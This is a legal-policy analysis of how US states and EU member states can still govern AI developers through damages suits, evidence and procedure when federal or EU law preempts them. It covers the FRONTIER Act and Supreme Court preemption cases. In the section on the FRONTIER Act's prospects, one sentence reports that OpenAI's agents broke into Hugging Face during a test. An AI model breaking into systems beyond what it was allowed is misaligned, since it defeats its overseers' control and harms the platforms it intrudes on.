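# How States Can Govern AI Through Lawsuits, Evidence and Procedure When Higher Law Sets the Rules

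## What can a lower jurisdiction still do when higher law fixes the rules?

In the United States and the European Union, two levels of government make law for the same people, and the higher level's law prevails when the two conflict. Congress can displace state law, and EU legislation overrides the law of member states. Bills in Congress would restrict, to varying degrees, states' power to regulate AI developers. The EU has adopted an AI Act and a new Product Liability Directive that limit what member states may add.

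Neither move abolishes the lower jurisdiction's courts. People who suffer harm can still sue in them, and states and member states still write much of the law those courts apply, including when a company owes damages, what the injured person has to prove, and which internal documents the company must hand over. A state that can no longer give developers orders may be able to get some of the same results through that law. Rules on testing, reporting and security exist to lower the risk that AI systems hurt people, in the worst case on a mass scale, and it is far from clear how much of that protection courts could supply instead. Dozens of court systems would also be working out the answers separately, and might reach inconsistent ones.

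### Preemption in the United States

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the US Constitution, makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds the judges of every state to it, even when their own state's law conflicts with it. When federal law displaces state law in this way, it is said to preempt it. According to GPO's *Article VI Supreme Law* (2022), a chapter of the government's annotated Constitution, litigants now argue about which state laws Congress meant a particular statute to displace, and rarely about what the clause means. Most preemption cases therefore depend on how courts interpret statutes.

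Under express preemption, Congress displaces state law explicitly, for example with a sentence in an AI statute that forbids states to regulate the testing of AI models. Courts can also infer preemption from a statute's structure and purpose when the text doesn't state it. In one form of this, field preemption, courts conclude that Congress left the states no room to regulate because the federal scheme is so thorough or the federal interest so dominant. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, lists nuclear safety, alien registration and locomotive equipment among the fields that the Supreme Court has treated this way.

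Conflict preemption requires a clash between federal law and a particular state law. In impossibility preemption, a company cannot obey both, as when federal law orders a developer to keep its test results secret and state law orders it to publish them. In obstacle preemption, the state law interferes with what Congress was trying to achieve. For example, if Congress deliberately let developers choose among several test methods and a state required one, a developer would have a decent argument that the state law was preempted.

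These categories are loose. The Supreme Court has found impossibility even where a company could have asked the federal government for permission to follow state law, or could have stopped selling the product, as Adkins and colleagues explain. And even if a statute's preemption clause leaves damages suits alone, a court may still dismiss a suit that it decides obstructs the statute's purpose. So anyone who wants to know what an AI bill would leave to the states has to read well beyond its preemption clause.

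The presumption against preemption favors the states. Courts are supposed to read a federal statute as preserving the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless Congress made the opposite purpose "clear and manifest". But states would be unwise to rely on it too heavily. The Supreme Court has called the presumption a cornerstone, yet it has decided several preemption cases without mentioning it. Since a 2016 Supreme Court decision, several federal appeals courts have held that the presumption no longer applies to express preemption clauses, while one has held that it still does in areas that states have historically regulated.

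When Congress passes a statute that preempts state law, it often includes a savings clause, which lists the state laws or lawsuits that are still allowed. Some savings clauses, which lawyers call anti-preemption provisions, provide that the statute does not displace certain state laws, or displaces them only where they are inconsistent with it. A few add that a state law giving consumers more protection does not count as inconsistent. Under a compliance savings clause, following the federal rules does not by itself release a company from liability under state law when it hurts someone. A remedies savings clause preserves the remedies that people already had in court.

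None of these works automatically. The Supreme Court has read an express preemption clause narrowly because of compliance clauses, but then held that implied preemption barred the same suits. It has taken a remedies clause to mean that Congress did not occupy the whole field, but that did not save state laws that conflicted with federal aims. The exact wording also matters, because some clauses protect the laws of a "State" without mentioning its cities and counties.

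Congress can also limit state power by the kind of law. Generally applicable laws bind everyone alike, without singling out AI or its developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) gives the example of statutes against deceptive business practices, which every state has and which cover chatbot companies and car dealers alike.

History gives some reason to expect that a federal AI law would leave states some room to act. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reviews technologies from aviation to genetically modified food and finds that Congress mostly preempted state law to keep conflicting rules from fragmenting a national industry, to restrain an outlier state, or to make use of federal expertise. It also finds that Congress rarely took over a whole policy area and normally replaced the state rules it removed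 with a federal one. The Congressional Research Service likewise describes broad preemption as uncommon in health and consumer protection, which federal and state governments have long regulated together.

But a provision in the 2025 budget bill would have broken this pattern by suspending state and local AI regulation for ten years, whether or not the state and local rules conflicted with any federal rule, and with no federal oversight to replace them (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

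### Primacy and harmonisation in the European Union

The EU treaties contain no clause giving EU law primacy over national law. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, established that principle in 1964. EUR-Lex's *Precedence of European law*, a summary in the EU's official legal database, explains the court's reasoning that member states had limited their own sovereignty to create a legal order binding on themselves and their nationals, so they could not then legislate against it. When national law contradicts EU law, a national court must apply the EU rule. The member states later endorsed this case law in a declaration attached to the treaties, EUR-Lex's *Declaration concerning primacy* (2016), which includes a legal opinion that the treaties still do not mention primacy and that the omission does not affect the principle.

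How much room primacy leaves member states depends partly on the type of act. Under Article 288 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012), a regulation, such as the AI Act, is binding in its entirety and directly applicable in every member state. A directive, such as the EU's product liability law, binds each member state only "as to the result to be achieved" and leaves the form and methods to national authorities, which have to pass their own law to put it into effect.

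People can invoke an EU regulation directly against each other in court, as EUR-Lex's *European Union regulations* sets out. If the national legislature has not properly written a directive into national law, however, an injured person cannot rely on the directive against the company that hurt her, though EUR-Lex's *European Union directives* notes that she may under some conditions claim compensation from the state for that failure.

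How much freedom EU law leaves member states usually depends more on the degree of harmonisation than on whether the law is a regulation or a directive. Under minimum harmonisation, EU law sets a minimum standard and member states may adopt stricter rules. For example, EU-OSHA's *National legislation on safety and health at work* explains that member states may protect workers more strictly than the directives require, and that safety law varies across Europe as a result. Under maximum harmonisation, member states may not adopt rules that are stricter or weaker than the EU standard.

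*Models of Harmonisation* (2018) calls the treaty "evasive" on whether member states may adopt stricter rules than an EU norm, so lawyers have to look at the wording and scope of each act. Much of the argument is about scope, because a ban on stricter national rules applies only to the matters the act covers. A directive that completely harmonises one kind of claim may not cover a related kind.

Minimum harmonisation is roughly like a US federal statute that preserves stricter state laws, and maximum harmonisation is roughly like express preemption. The court systems differ more. The United States has a full set of federal courts alongside the state ones, while the EU relies on national courts to apply most of its law. Where EU law sets no court procedure, member states set their own, a power called procedural autonomy. But they may not treat claims based on EU law worse than similar domestic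 claims, or make EU rights practically impossible to use. The EU can also legislate on procedure, and its rules then override the national ones.

### Damages, proof and procedure

The powers that remain to a lower jurisdiction fall under three headings: tort, evidence and procedure.

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for damages, and tort law determines who pays for the harm. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) describes its purposes as compensating people, deterring dangerous conduct and punishing that conduct.

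The most common tort is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. To prove causation, she must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that it was closely enough connected to the breach that a reasonable defendant could have foreseen it. When a stranger has misused a developer's AI model, the second part of causation may be harder to prove than the first.

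Under strict product liability, a claimant who shows that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect injured her can recover damages even if the seller took all possible care. One rationale is that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than a consumer can. Damages in either kind of case are normally meant to compensate the injured person for her losses, but a court may add punitive damages for especially bad conduct.

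The law of evidence determines what someone must prove in court and which side must prove it. The burden of proof usually lies on the claimant, who in an American civil case typically must show that her version is more likely than not. The burden can decide a case by itself, because if nobody can explain why a model produced the output that led to an injury, the side that carries the burden loses. A legislature can move the burden with a rebuttable presumption, which is a fact that the court takes as proved unless the other side disproves it. For instance, a state might provide that if a developer has kept no safety records, the court presumes that it did no safety testing. The developer could then no longer win by staying silent and would have to produce evidence that it tested.

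Procedural rules determine who may sue, in which court, by what deadline, and whether thousands of people with small losses can sue together. They also govern disclosure, called discovery in the United States, in which a court orders one side to give relevant documents to the other. Disclosure may matter more for AI than for most products because the company holds the test results, internal warnings and records of who decided what.

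A US state writes rules of evidence and procedure only for its own courts. When a case goes to federal court, the court usually still applies state tort law to decide liability, but it follows federal rules on expert witnesses and class actions, which Congress can change.

Lawsuits, evidence and procedure can stand in for a missing rule. Suppose Congress forbids states to order AI developers to test their models. A developer releases an untested model, which gives a user instructions that lead to an explosion in a block of flats. A neighbour sues the developer for negligence in state court. Disclosure turns up emails in which engineers asked for two weeks of testing and a manager refused because of the launch date. The jury finds that a reasonable developer would have tested the model, and awards damages. Other developers' lawyers will read about the verdict, and some will advise testing,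 even though the state has not ordered it.

Critics of such suits would answer that this is in effect a testing requirement. Adkins and colleagues collect the arguments of businesses that favour broad preemption, which say that courts deciding case by case are badly placed to set nationwide standards, and that juries and elected state judges lack the information that expert regulators have. Their opponents reply that regulators can never foresee every harmful thing a company might do, and that the common law fills the gaps. Both points seem right, but they do not settle whether a given federal statute displaces the neighbour's suit. That depends on the statute's wording and on what a court takes its purpose to be.

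### Control before harm and control after it

A testing rule and a negligence verdict may push a developer towards the same conduct, but at different times. Ex ante control sets requirements before any harm has happened, such as getting a licence, running tests or reporting results. Ex post control attaches consequences afterwards. Fu and Phillips-Robins illustrate the contrast with discrimination law. Courts typically find liability only after someone has discriminated, and mostly against the employer or landlord who did it. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, by contrast, put duties on developers before anyone had used their systems.

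Economists' standard account of when liability works better than regulation comes from Shavell (1984), *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. It names four considerations: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. A developer generally knows its own model better than a state agency does, which favours liability, because liability lets the developer choose its own precautions. Possible harm that is very large or hard to trace favours regulation, because the developer might be unable to pay for it or might escape being sued.

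In a hypothetical case, a developer can spend $20 million on tests that would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 billion disaster. The tests would prevent $100 million in expected harm, so they are well worth it for society. But if the developer has only $10 billion to lose, its expected liability is $10 million, or $5 million if there is an even chance that nobody sues it successfully. A developer that looks only at its own costs would then skip the tests, however good the tort law is. If it could pay for a harm in full and could not escape liability, it would weigh the cost of testing against the whole expected loss and make the right choice for society.

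Regulators go wrong for a different reason, because they may not know how large the risk is or which precautions are worth their cost. Shavell (1984) concluded in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, that neither liability nor regulation alone produces the right level of care and that using both is generally better. A federal statute that preempts state regulation but allows state lawsuits leaves states with only liability. The country still has both tools if Congress enacts strong federal rules. If those rules are weak or absent, state courts must deter harm alone, including the very large harms that the threat of damages deters least.

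## What would the US federal proposals take from the states, and what would they leave?

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general preemption of state AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the past year's main attempts at preemption as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. States can therefore still regulate AI developers within the limits set by the Constitution and older federal statutes.

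The bills matter anyway, because their wording shows which powers a future statute might take from the states. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, is the most developed. It would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in three subject areas, but it has no provision about damages suits against developers. It would, however, bar most suits after a catastrophe against the licensed auditors who would check the largest developers' safety work.

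### Attempts without a statute

The broadest proposal was the ten-year moratorium that the Senate removed from the budget bill on July 1, 2025. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), it would have displaced every state AI law that was not generally applicable. After it failed, the administration looked for ways to get a similar result without Congress.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It tells the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to contest state AI laws. It also denies states with "onerous" AI laws some federal broadband money that does not pay for building networks. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that the order itself cannot do so, because the Supremacy Clause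 gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, not to a president's instructions to his own officials. But the task force can still ask a court to hold that the Constitution or an existing statute already forbids a state law, and a state may decide that keeping its AI law is not worth losing the broadband money.

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement that treats laws such as Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with federal regulation. Taken literally, that only restates conflict preemption, but naming laws like Colorado's as candidates for it is contentious. EPIC answered that the agency has no authority to preempt state law, and in any case a court would have to decide whether a conflict exists.

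Colorado's 2024 Act also faced a lawsuit from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department intervened against the state. Before any court ruled, the legislature rewrote the Act, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. The new law, SB 189, relies mainly on notice. It covers technology that processes personal data and produces outputs used to make, guide or assist decisions about individuals. EPIC complained that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

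The suits therefore left no precedent, and their legal theories remain untested. It is hard to tell how much they contributed to the rewrite. The 2024 Act was already controversial, and the legislature may have had its own reasons for wanting the replacement, which Bullock describes as less onerous and friendlier to business. Still, the episode shows that a state can give up a law under pressure without losing a case.

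On March 20, 2026, the White House published recommendations for legislation that would set a "minimally burdensome national standard". The recommendations do not displace state law unless Congress acts on them, but one concerns liability for other people's crimes and would matter a great deal in court if adopted.

### The bargain in the June draft

The proposals since the moratorium have become narrower in subject, though not always in duration.

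| Proposal | What states could not do | For how long | What it expressly leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill moratorium (removed July 2025) | Regulate AI models and systems | Ten years | Generally applicable laws |
| Great American AI Act draft, section 121 (June 2026) | Enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model | Three years | Generally applicable laws; laws on activities at or after a model's deployment |
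| FRONTIER Act, section 9 (July 2026) | Impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting | No end date | Generally applicable laws; rules for deployers and users; protection of minors; the state's own purchases and use. No mention of common law |
| Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act (outline, November 2026) | Keep laws that protect less than the federal bill | Full text not yet released in late November | State laws that protect more than the federal bill |

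Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Roll Call (2026) reported that it was 269 pages long and that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over its three-year preemption. Much of the draft has little to do with preemption. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards among the draft's subjects.

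California, New York and Illinois have laws on catastrophic risk from the most capable models. All three require frontier developers to report serious incidents and to publish a safety framework, a document on how the company assesses and reduces such risks. Illinois also requires outside audits. The June draft would have created federal versions of these duties and, in return, stopped states from regulating model development.

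Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the federal half of the trade was good because a federal agency could write detailed rules on what a framework must contain. California's law has no such mechanism, and he pointed out that xAI complies by publishing a bare-bones framework in general terms. He also doubted that Illinois could run a demanding audit programme for technology companies in other states. But he concluded that the draft as written would do more harm than good because of section 121.

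### How much did "model development" cover?

Section 121 would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Bullock observes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how courts would read it. He places it between two phrases Congress has used, one broader and one narrower. The broader phrase, "relating to", covers any law connected to the subject, while "expressly regulates", from the CAN-SPAM Act on commercial email, covers only laws that name the subject in their text.

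He expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording. In his main example, *National Meat Association v. Harris*, federal law kept states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, but California had banned the sale of certain pig meat. The Supreme Court held the ban preempted because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". By the same reasoning, a state could not escape section 121 by writing a training requirement as a condition for offering a chatbot.

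On this reading, the draft would displace a good deal of state law. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly displace Texas's AI statute, which among other things prohibits developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He thinks the same of Colorado's replacement law, a California statute on documenting training data, and some California privacy regulations on automated decisions. He is less sure about child-safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's. They apply to the companies that operate chatbots, but he suspects that some of their requirements can realistically be met only in training.

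*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* responds that Bullock misreads the draft by writing "AI development" where the text has "AI model development". The draft defines a model as a set of parameter values or weights, the numbers that a system learns in training, as distinct from an AI system or product built around the model. A few companies train cutting-edge models, while huge numbers of people and firms build applications on top of them, and "developers" in state laws mostly refers to those who build applications. The draft also expressly preserves state laws on activities at or after a model's deployment, including laws on any product that incorporates the model.

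The reply then goes through Bullock's list. Texas's law hardly regulates model development, because the attorney general cannot seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. Most developers covered by Colorado's law do not train models. An operator can comply with Idaho's law through age settings, output filters, crisis protocols and human review, and the law shields model developers from liability for violations by other companies' chatbots. But the author accepts that the draft would reach the state frontier laws, parts of the California training-data statute and some of the privacy regulations.

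The reply is more persuasive on most of these examples, since the definitions and the saving clause for deployment are clear enough. But it understates how much state regulation the draft would displace. The draft's definition of development includes fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, and any other substantial change to a model's weights. Many firms that could never afford to train a frontier model can do that. A state rule on how a software supplier may fine-tune a model that screens job applicants would be a rule about model development under the draft, even if the supplier is nothing like a frontier lab.

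Bullock's most important objection also holds after the correction. He worried less about existing laws than about those that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as models become more dangerous and tougher laws become politically possible. Rules on how companies train and test dangerous models regulate model development on either reading.

Their examples are all statutes and regulations. Neither addresses whether section 121 would have stopped an injured person from suing for negligence, and the ordinary duty of reasonable care would be hard to describe as a law "specifically" regulating AI models.

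### Three subject areas instead of "development"

Bullock had suggested that a one-to-one trade would be very reasonable, with federal rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting replacing only the state rules on the same subjects. The sponsors moved a long way towards that in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23, 2026, after seven weeks of comments on the draft. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, presents the act as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state regulation. Capitol Releases quotes Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws.

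The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would put duties on companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

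Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model it releases and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. "Large" developers would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly outside audit of whether they followed it. "Very large" developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor with a federal licence, to assess whether their precautions are good enough. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

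In exchange, section 9 would forbid states and their cities and counties to "adopt or enforce any law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- **Transparency:** what a developer discloses to a state, the public or anyone else about its handling of catastrophic risks, its test results or the relevant features of its models.
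- **Outside auditing:** assessment or certification of the developer's risk management by someone else, including any approval that a state might require before release.
- **Incident reporting:** what a developer reports to a government body about safety or security incidents and other events that bear on catastrophic harm.

The word "new" is ambiguous. It might mean obligations that a state adds after the federal Act takes effect, in which case California could keep enforcing its existing law but not extend it. It might also mean obligations beyond the federal ones, which would let states enforce identical duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office suggests a broader reading of the clause, since it describes the clause as aimed at the existing California, New York and Illinois statutes. But a court would start from the text, and California's lawyers would certainly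 cite the word "new".

If section 9 does reach existing laws, states would lose their powers before developers had to meet the federal requirements. The section has no start date of its own, so it would take effect on the day the bill became law. Large developers would then have up to a year to publish a federal framework and arrange an audit. Very large developers might have longer to hire a verifier, because their year begins only when the government licenses one that can take on clients. Until the federal framework requirement applied, California could be unable to enforce its own.

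The definition of a "large" frontier developer also leaves a gap. A developer qualifies only if, over three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet would fail the revenue test. It would have to send the federal government release and incident reports, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit, and section 9 would stop states from requiring either.

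The incident-reporting area may also extend beyond frontier companies. The other two areas depend on the phrase "catastrophic risks", which the bill defines by reference to frontier models. The incident area includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without that limit, and the section defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns a model. So a small medical AI company could at least argue that a state can't make it report model failures, even though the bill would not require those reports either.

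Section 9 is in one respect narrower than its sponsors suggest when they speak of a single national standard. The three areas it covers all concern information about safety work or outside checks on it. None of them plainly covers a state law that orders a developer to run its own tests, to secure its model weights against theft, or to keep a model off the market until it has fixed a known danger. Under the June draft, such laws would clearly have counted as regulating model development.

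A developer would answer that one of the savings clauses in section 9 lets states regulate deployers only if the states put no substantive obligations on developers regarding "model development, training, evaluation, or release". That suggests the drafters expected such obligations to be barred, even though the operative ban doesn't go that far. A court could also find that a state testing rule obstructs the federal scheme.

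Even if the state won that argument, it would have trouble enforcing the rule. It could order a developer to test a model but could not make the developer submit the results or undergo an outside audit. It might learn whether the developer had obeyed only through an investigation or a lawsuit after something went wrong.

### What the bill would leave to the states

Section 9 lists four state powers that it does not affect. States could still apply generally applicable laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers". They could regulate those who deploy or use AI systems, for instance under consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal or privacy law, as long as those rules also do not target developers. They could pass laws to protect minors from harm by AI systems, including requirements on self-harm content and age verification. They could also set rules for the AI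 that state governments buy and use.

Tort law is not on the list. The section does not mention common law, negligence, product liability or damages, and no other section of the bill preserves them. The bill has no compliance savings clause, but it also does not make following the federal rules a defence. Claimants would have to rely on the saving for generally applicable laws, or argue that a damages award is not a "new substantive obligation".

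Some claims would be easier to defend than others. A claim that a developer should have tested its model before releasing it concerns the developer's own conduct and touches none of the three areas directly. A claim that the developer should have warned the public about a catastrophic risk looks much more like the first area, because it depends on a duty to disclose. A developer might even object to handing over test results in a lawsuit, since the transparency area includes disclosure to any "other person". But a court order under ordinary procedural rules looks like an application of general law.

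The bill could help claimants in one respect, by preserving evidence. Large developers would have to keep unredacted copies of their compliance audits for as long as the model remains in use and for five years afterwards. Very large developers and their verifiers would have to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years. The bill exempts the verifiers' reports from federal freedom-of-information requests, but it creates no privilege that would keep them out of a lawsuit against the developer, so a lawyer who knows that a report exists could ask a court for it.

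States could also help enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general who opted in would receive incident reports and redacted audit reports, and could sue a developer for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The state would have to notify the federal attorney general, who could intervene in the case. If the federal government had already sued over the same violations, the state could not sue, and if the federal government sued later, the state's case would have to wait.

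This power matters, especially if a future administration loses interest in enforcement. But it lets states enforce only the standards that Congress and the Commerce Department have written. The penalties do not compensate an injured person, and the bill gives her no federal claim against the developer.

### Provisions that would close the courts directly

The effect of section 9 on damages suits depends on interpretation. Two other proposals would restrict liability more openly.

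The first is the White House recommendation of March 2026 that Congress should stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Many of the worst possible harms would fit that description, because anyone who used a model to help build a weapon or attack a power grid would be committing a crime. The recommendation has no statutory text, so whether injured people could still sue would depend on how Congress drafted the law. They could if "penalise" meant only fines and prosecutions. But if the statute used a word that also covered damages, the developer in the exploding block of flats example could have the neighbour's case thrown out because the user broke the law, however little testing the developer had done.

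The second is the FRONTIER Act's immunity for independent verification organisations. If a verifier held a federal licence when it assessed a model, nobody could sue it under federal or state law for losses from a catastrophic risk of that model. The only exception would be a federal claim for death or serious physical injury that the verifier caused by wilful misconduct.

The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from the PREP Act, a federal statute that protects makers of vaccines and other products during public health emergencies. The verifier must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without legal or factual justification, and in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit.

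Suppose a verifier approves a model after skipping half of its planned tests to save money. An attacker then uses the model to shut down a regional power grid. Businesses lose $20 billion in property, and twelve hospital patients die. The businesses have no claim against the verifier, because the exception does not cover property. The patients' families may sue, but only in a federal court, and they must prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual one of more likely than not. Skipping tests to save money is careless and perhaps reckless, but the families would struggle to show that the verifier intended to achieve a wrongful purpose.

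The families would also have to describe what the verifier knew and intended before they could obtain its emails or working papers. The bill allows no discovery until the court has ruled on the verifier's motion to dismiss, or until the time to file one has passed. The relevant parts of the published report may also be redacted. Even with strong evidence, the families would lose if the verifier had acted consistently with its duties under the bill and with the regulations, guidelines or recommendations of the responsible Commerce official.

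The immunity protects only the verifier. The families and the businesses could still sue the developer, as far as section 9 and state law allow. It also doesn't protect the outside auditors who do the yearly compliance audits of large developers, unless they are licensed verifiers too.

A sensible reason to protect verifiers is that a single catastrophe could bankrupt a small auditing firm many times over, and few firms might take the work without protection. The sponsors were evidently unsure there would be enough verifiers, because the bill requires a yearly federal report on the number of licensed verifiers, their capacity and barriers to entry.

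The drawback is that the threat of a lawsuit disappears where it could be useful. In Illinois, developers choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects those auditors to compete to be the least troublesome, with only the uncertain prospect of tort liability to discourage rubber-stamping. The FRONTIER Act would remove most of that prospect and rely on licensing instead. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the industry, and they could lose their licence if models they had verified turned out not to meet the bill's standard for risk. Licensing might work better than lawsuits if the Commerce Department takes it seriously. Writing about the June draft, Bullock thought it far from clear that the department would make it a priority, given Secretary Howard Lutnick's general scepticism about AI safety concerns.

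Full immunity seems to go further than is needed to protect verifiers from bankruptcy. Congress could instead cap the damages a verifier must pay or require it to carry insurance, and either would limit that risk while leaving some penalty for careless work.

### A federal floor and the next Congress

The FRONTIER Act is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted the committee to amend and vote on it in September. He also wanted new language on containing AI systems, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

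On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The update would replace the ban in section 9 with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal bill and override weaker ones. In EU terms, the bill would move from close to maximum harmonisation to minimum harmonisation.

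This would give states back most of what section 9 takes. California could keep its framework requirement if it were stricter than the federal one, and Illinois could require tougher audits. Developers would also find it harder to argue that damages suits frustrate Congress's purpose, because a Congress that accepts stricter state rules presumably doesn't want the federal rules to be the limit of a developer's responsibility.

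But someone would have to decide which laws are more protective, and that can be difficult. One state might require incident reports within 24 hours instead of 72 but cover fewer kinds of incident. Another might require more detailed public disclosure, which helps outside researchers but may also help people get around a model's safeguards. A court could reach different results depending on whether it compared the laws as a whole or provision by provision. The wording of the full bill may settle this. It will also matter whether the bill keeps the auditors' immunity.

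Companies that want one national rulebook would gain much less from a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the argument of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an industry trade group. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

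The bill count shows that states are active on AI, but not how many of the laws conflict or apply to the same companies. The savings figure is weaker evidence because it depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also does not apply to the FRONTIER Act, which would leave most state AI laws in place even in its July version.

After the November elections, Democrats are set to hold both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect that the result won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A broad ban on state regulation now looks unlikely to pass, while a federal floor has better prospects in the House than it had in July. A floor would still need enough Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. It would then need either the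 signature of a president who set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, or two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override his veto.

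## If states may not regulate AI, may their courts still award damages?

The preemption clauses proposed for AI would stop states from enforcing certain laws, regulations or requirements, and none mentions negligence or product liability. If one became law, a developer sued for damages would argue that the clause covers the suit anyway. Makers of cigarettes, heart devices, weedkillers and boat engines have made the same argument in the US Supreme Court, and the results depended heavily on Congress's wording.

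If the words of the clause do not cover the suit, the company can still fall back on implied preemption.

### Whether a "requirement" can come from judges

In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a suit against three cigarette makers by the family of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who had died of lung cancer. The case involved two versions of a federal preemption clause. Under the 1965 version, no state could require any other "statement relating to smoking and health" on packages that carried the federal warning, or in advertisements for them. The Court held that this barred legislatures and agencies from mandating warnings but did not bar damages suits. It reasoned in part that Congress had said it wanted to avoid diverse "regulations", a word that most naturally refers to rules that a legislature or agency enacts.

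In 1969 Congress replaced the clause with a ban on any state "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" in cigarette advertising or promotion. Four justices read these words as covering common-law duties too, because a duty to warn is an obligation whether it comes from a legislature or a judge. Two more would have barred every claim, and the other three would have barred none. Six justices therefore agreed that the ban blocked the claim that advertisements after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings.

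The family could still claim that the companies had tested and researched their cigarettes carelessly, as long as the claim didn't depend on advertising. They could also sue over express promises in the advertisements, because a company makes such promises voluntarily and the state does not impose them.

By 2008 a clear majority of the justices accepted that "requirement" normally includes common-law duties. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery when his doctor inflated it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter after a detailed safety review, and the statute barred state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court held 8–1 that Riegel could not sue on the theory that the approved design or label should have been safer. Justice Scalia reasoned that a jury sees the patient a device has hurt but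 not the patients it has helped, so its judgment deserves less protection than a state regulation that at least weighs the harm against the benefit.

The Court read different words more narrowly in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002). Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat, and the propeller killed her. Her husband sued the engine's maker for not fitting a propeller guard. The federal boating statute kept states from enforcing "a law or regulation" that set a different safety standard for boats or their equipment. The justices unanimously allowed the suit. They thought "a law or regulation" suggested separate enactments. They also reasoned that if "law" included the common law, it would include regulations too, and Congress would not have needed the second word. The statute also had a savings clause for common-law liability.

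Mercury Marine also argued that the suit was barred because the Coast Guard had considered requiring propeller guards and decided against it. The Court answered that an agency's decision not to regulate does not by itself prevent others from regulating. An AI developer therefore could not easily defeat a suit just by showing that a federal agency had considered a safety measure and left it optional.

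### Suits over duties that match the federal ones

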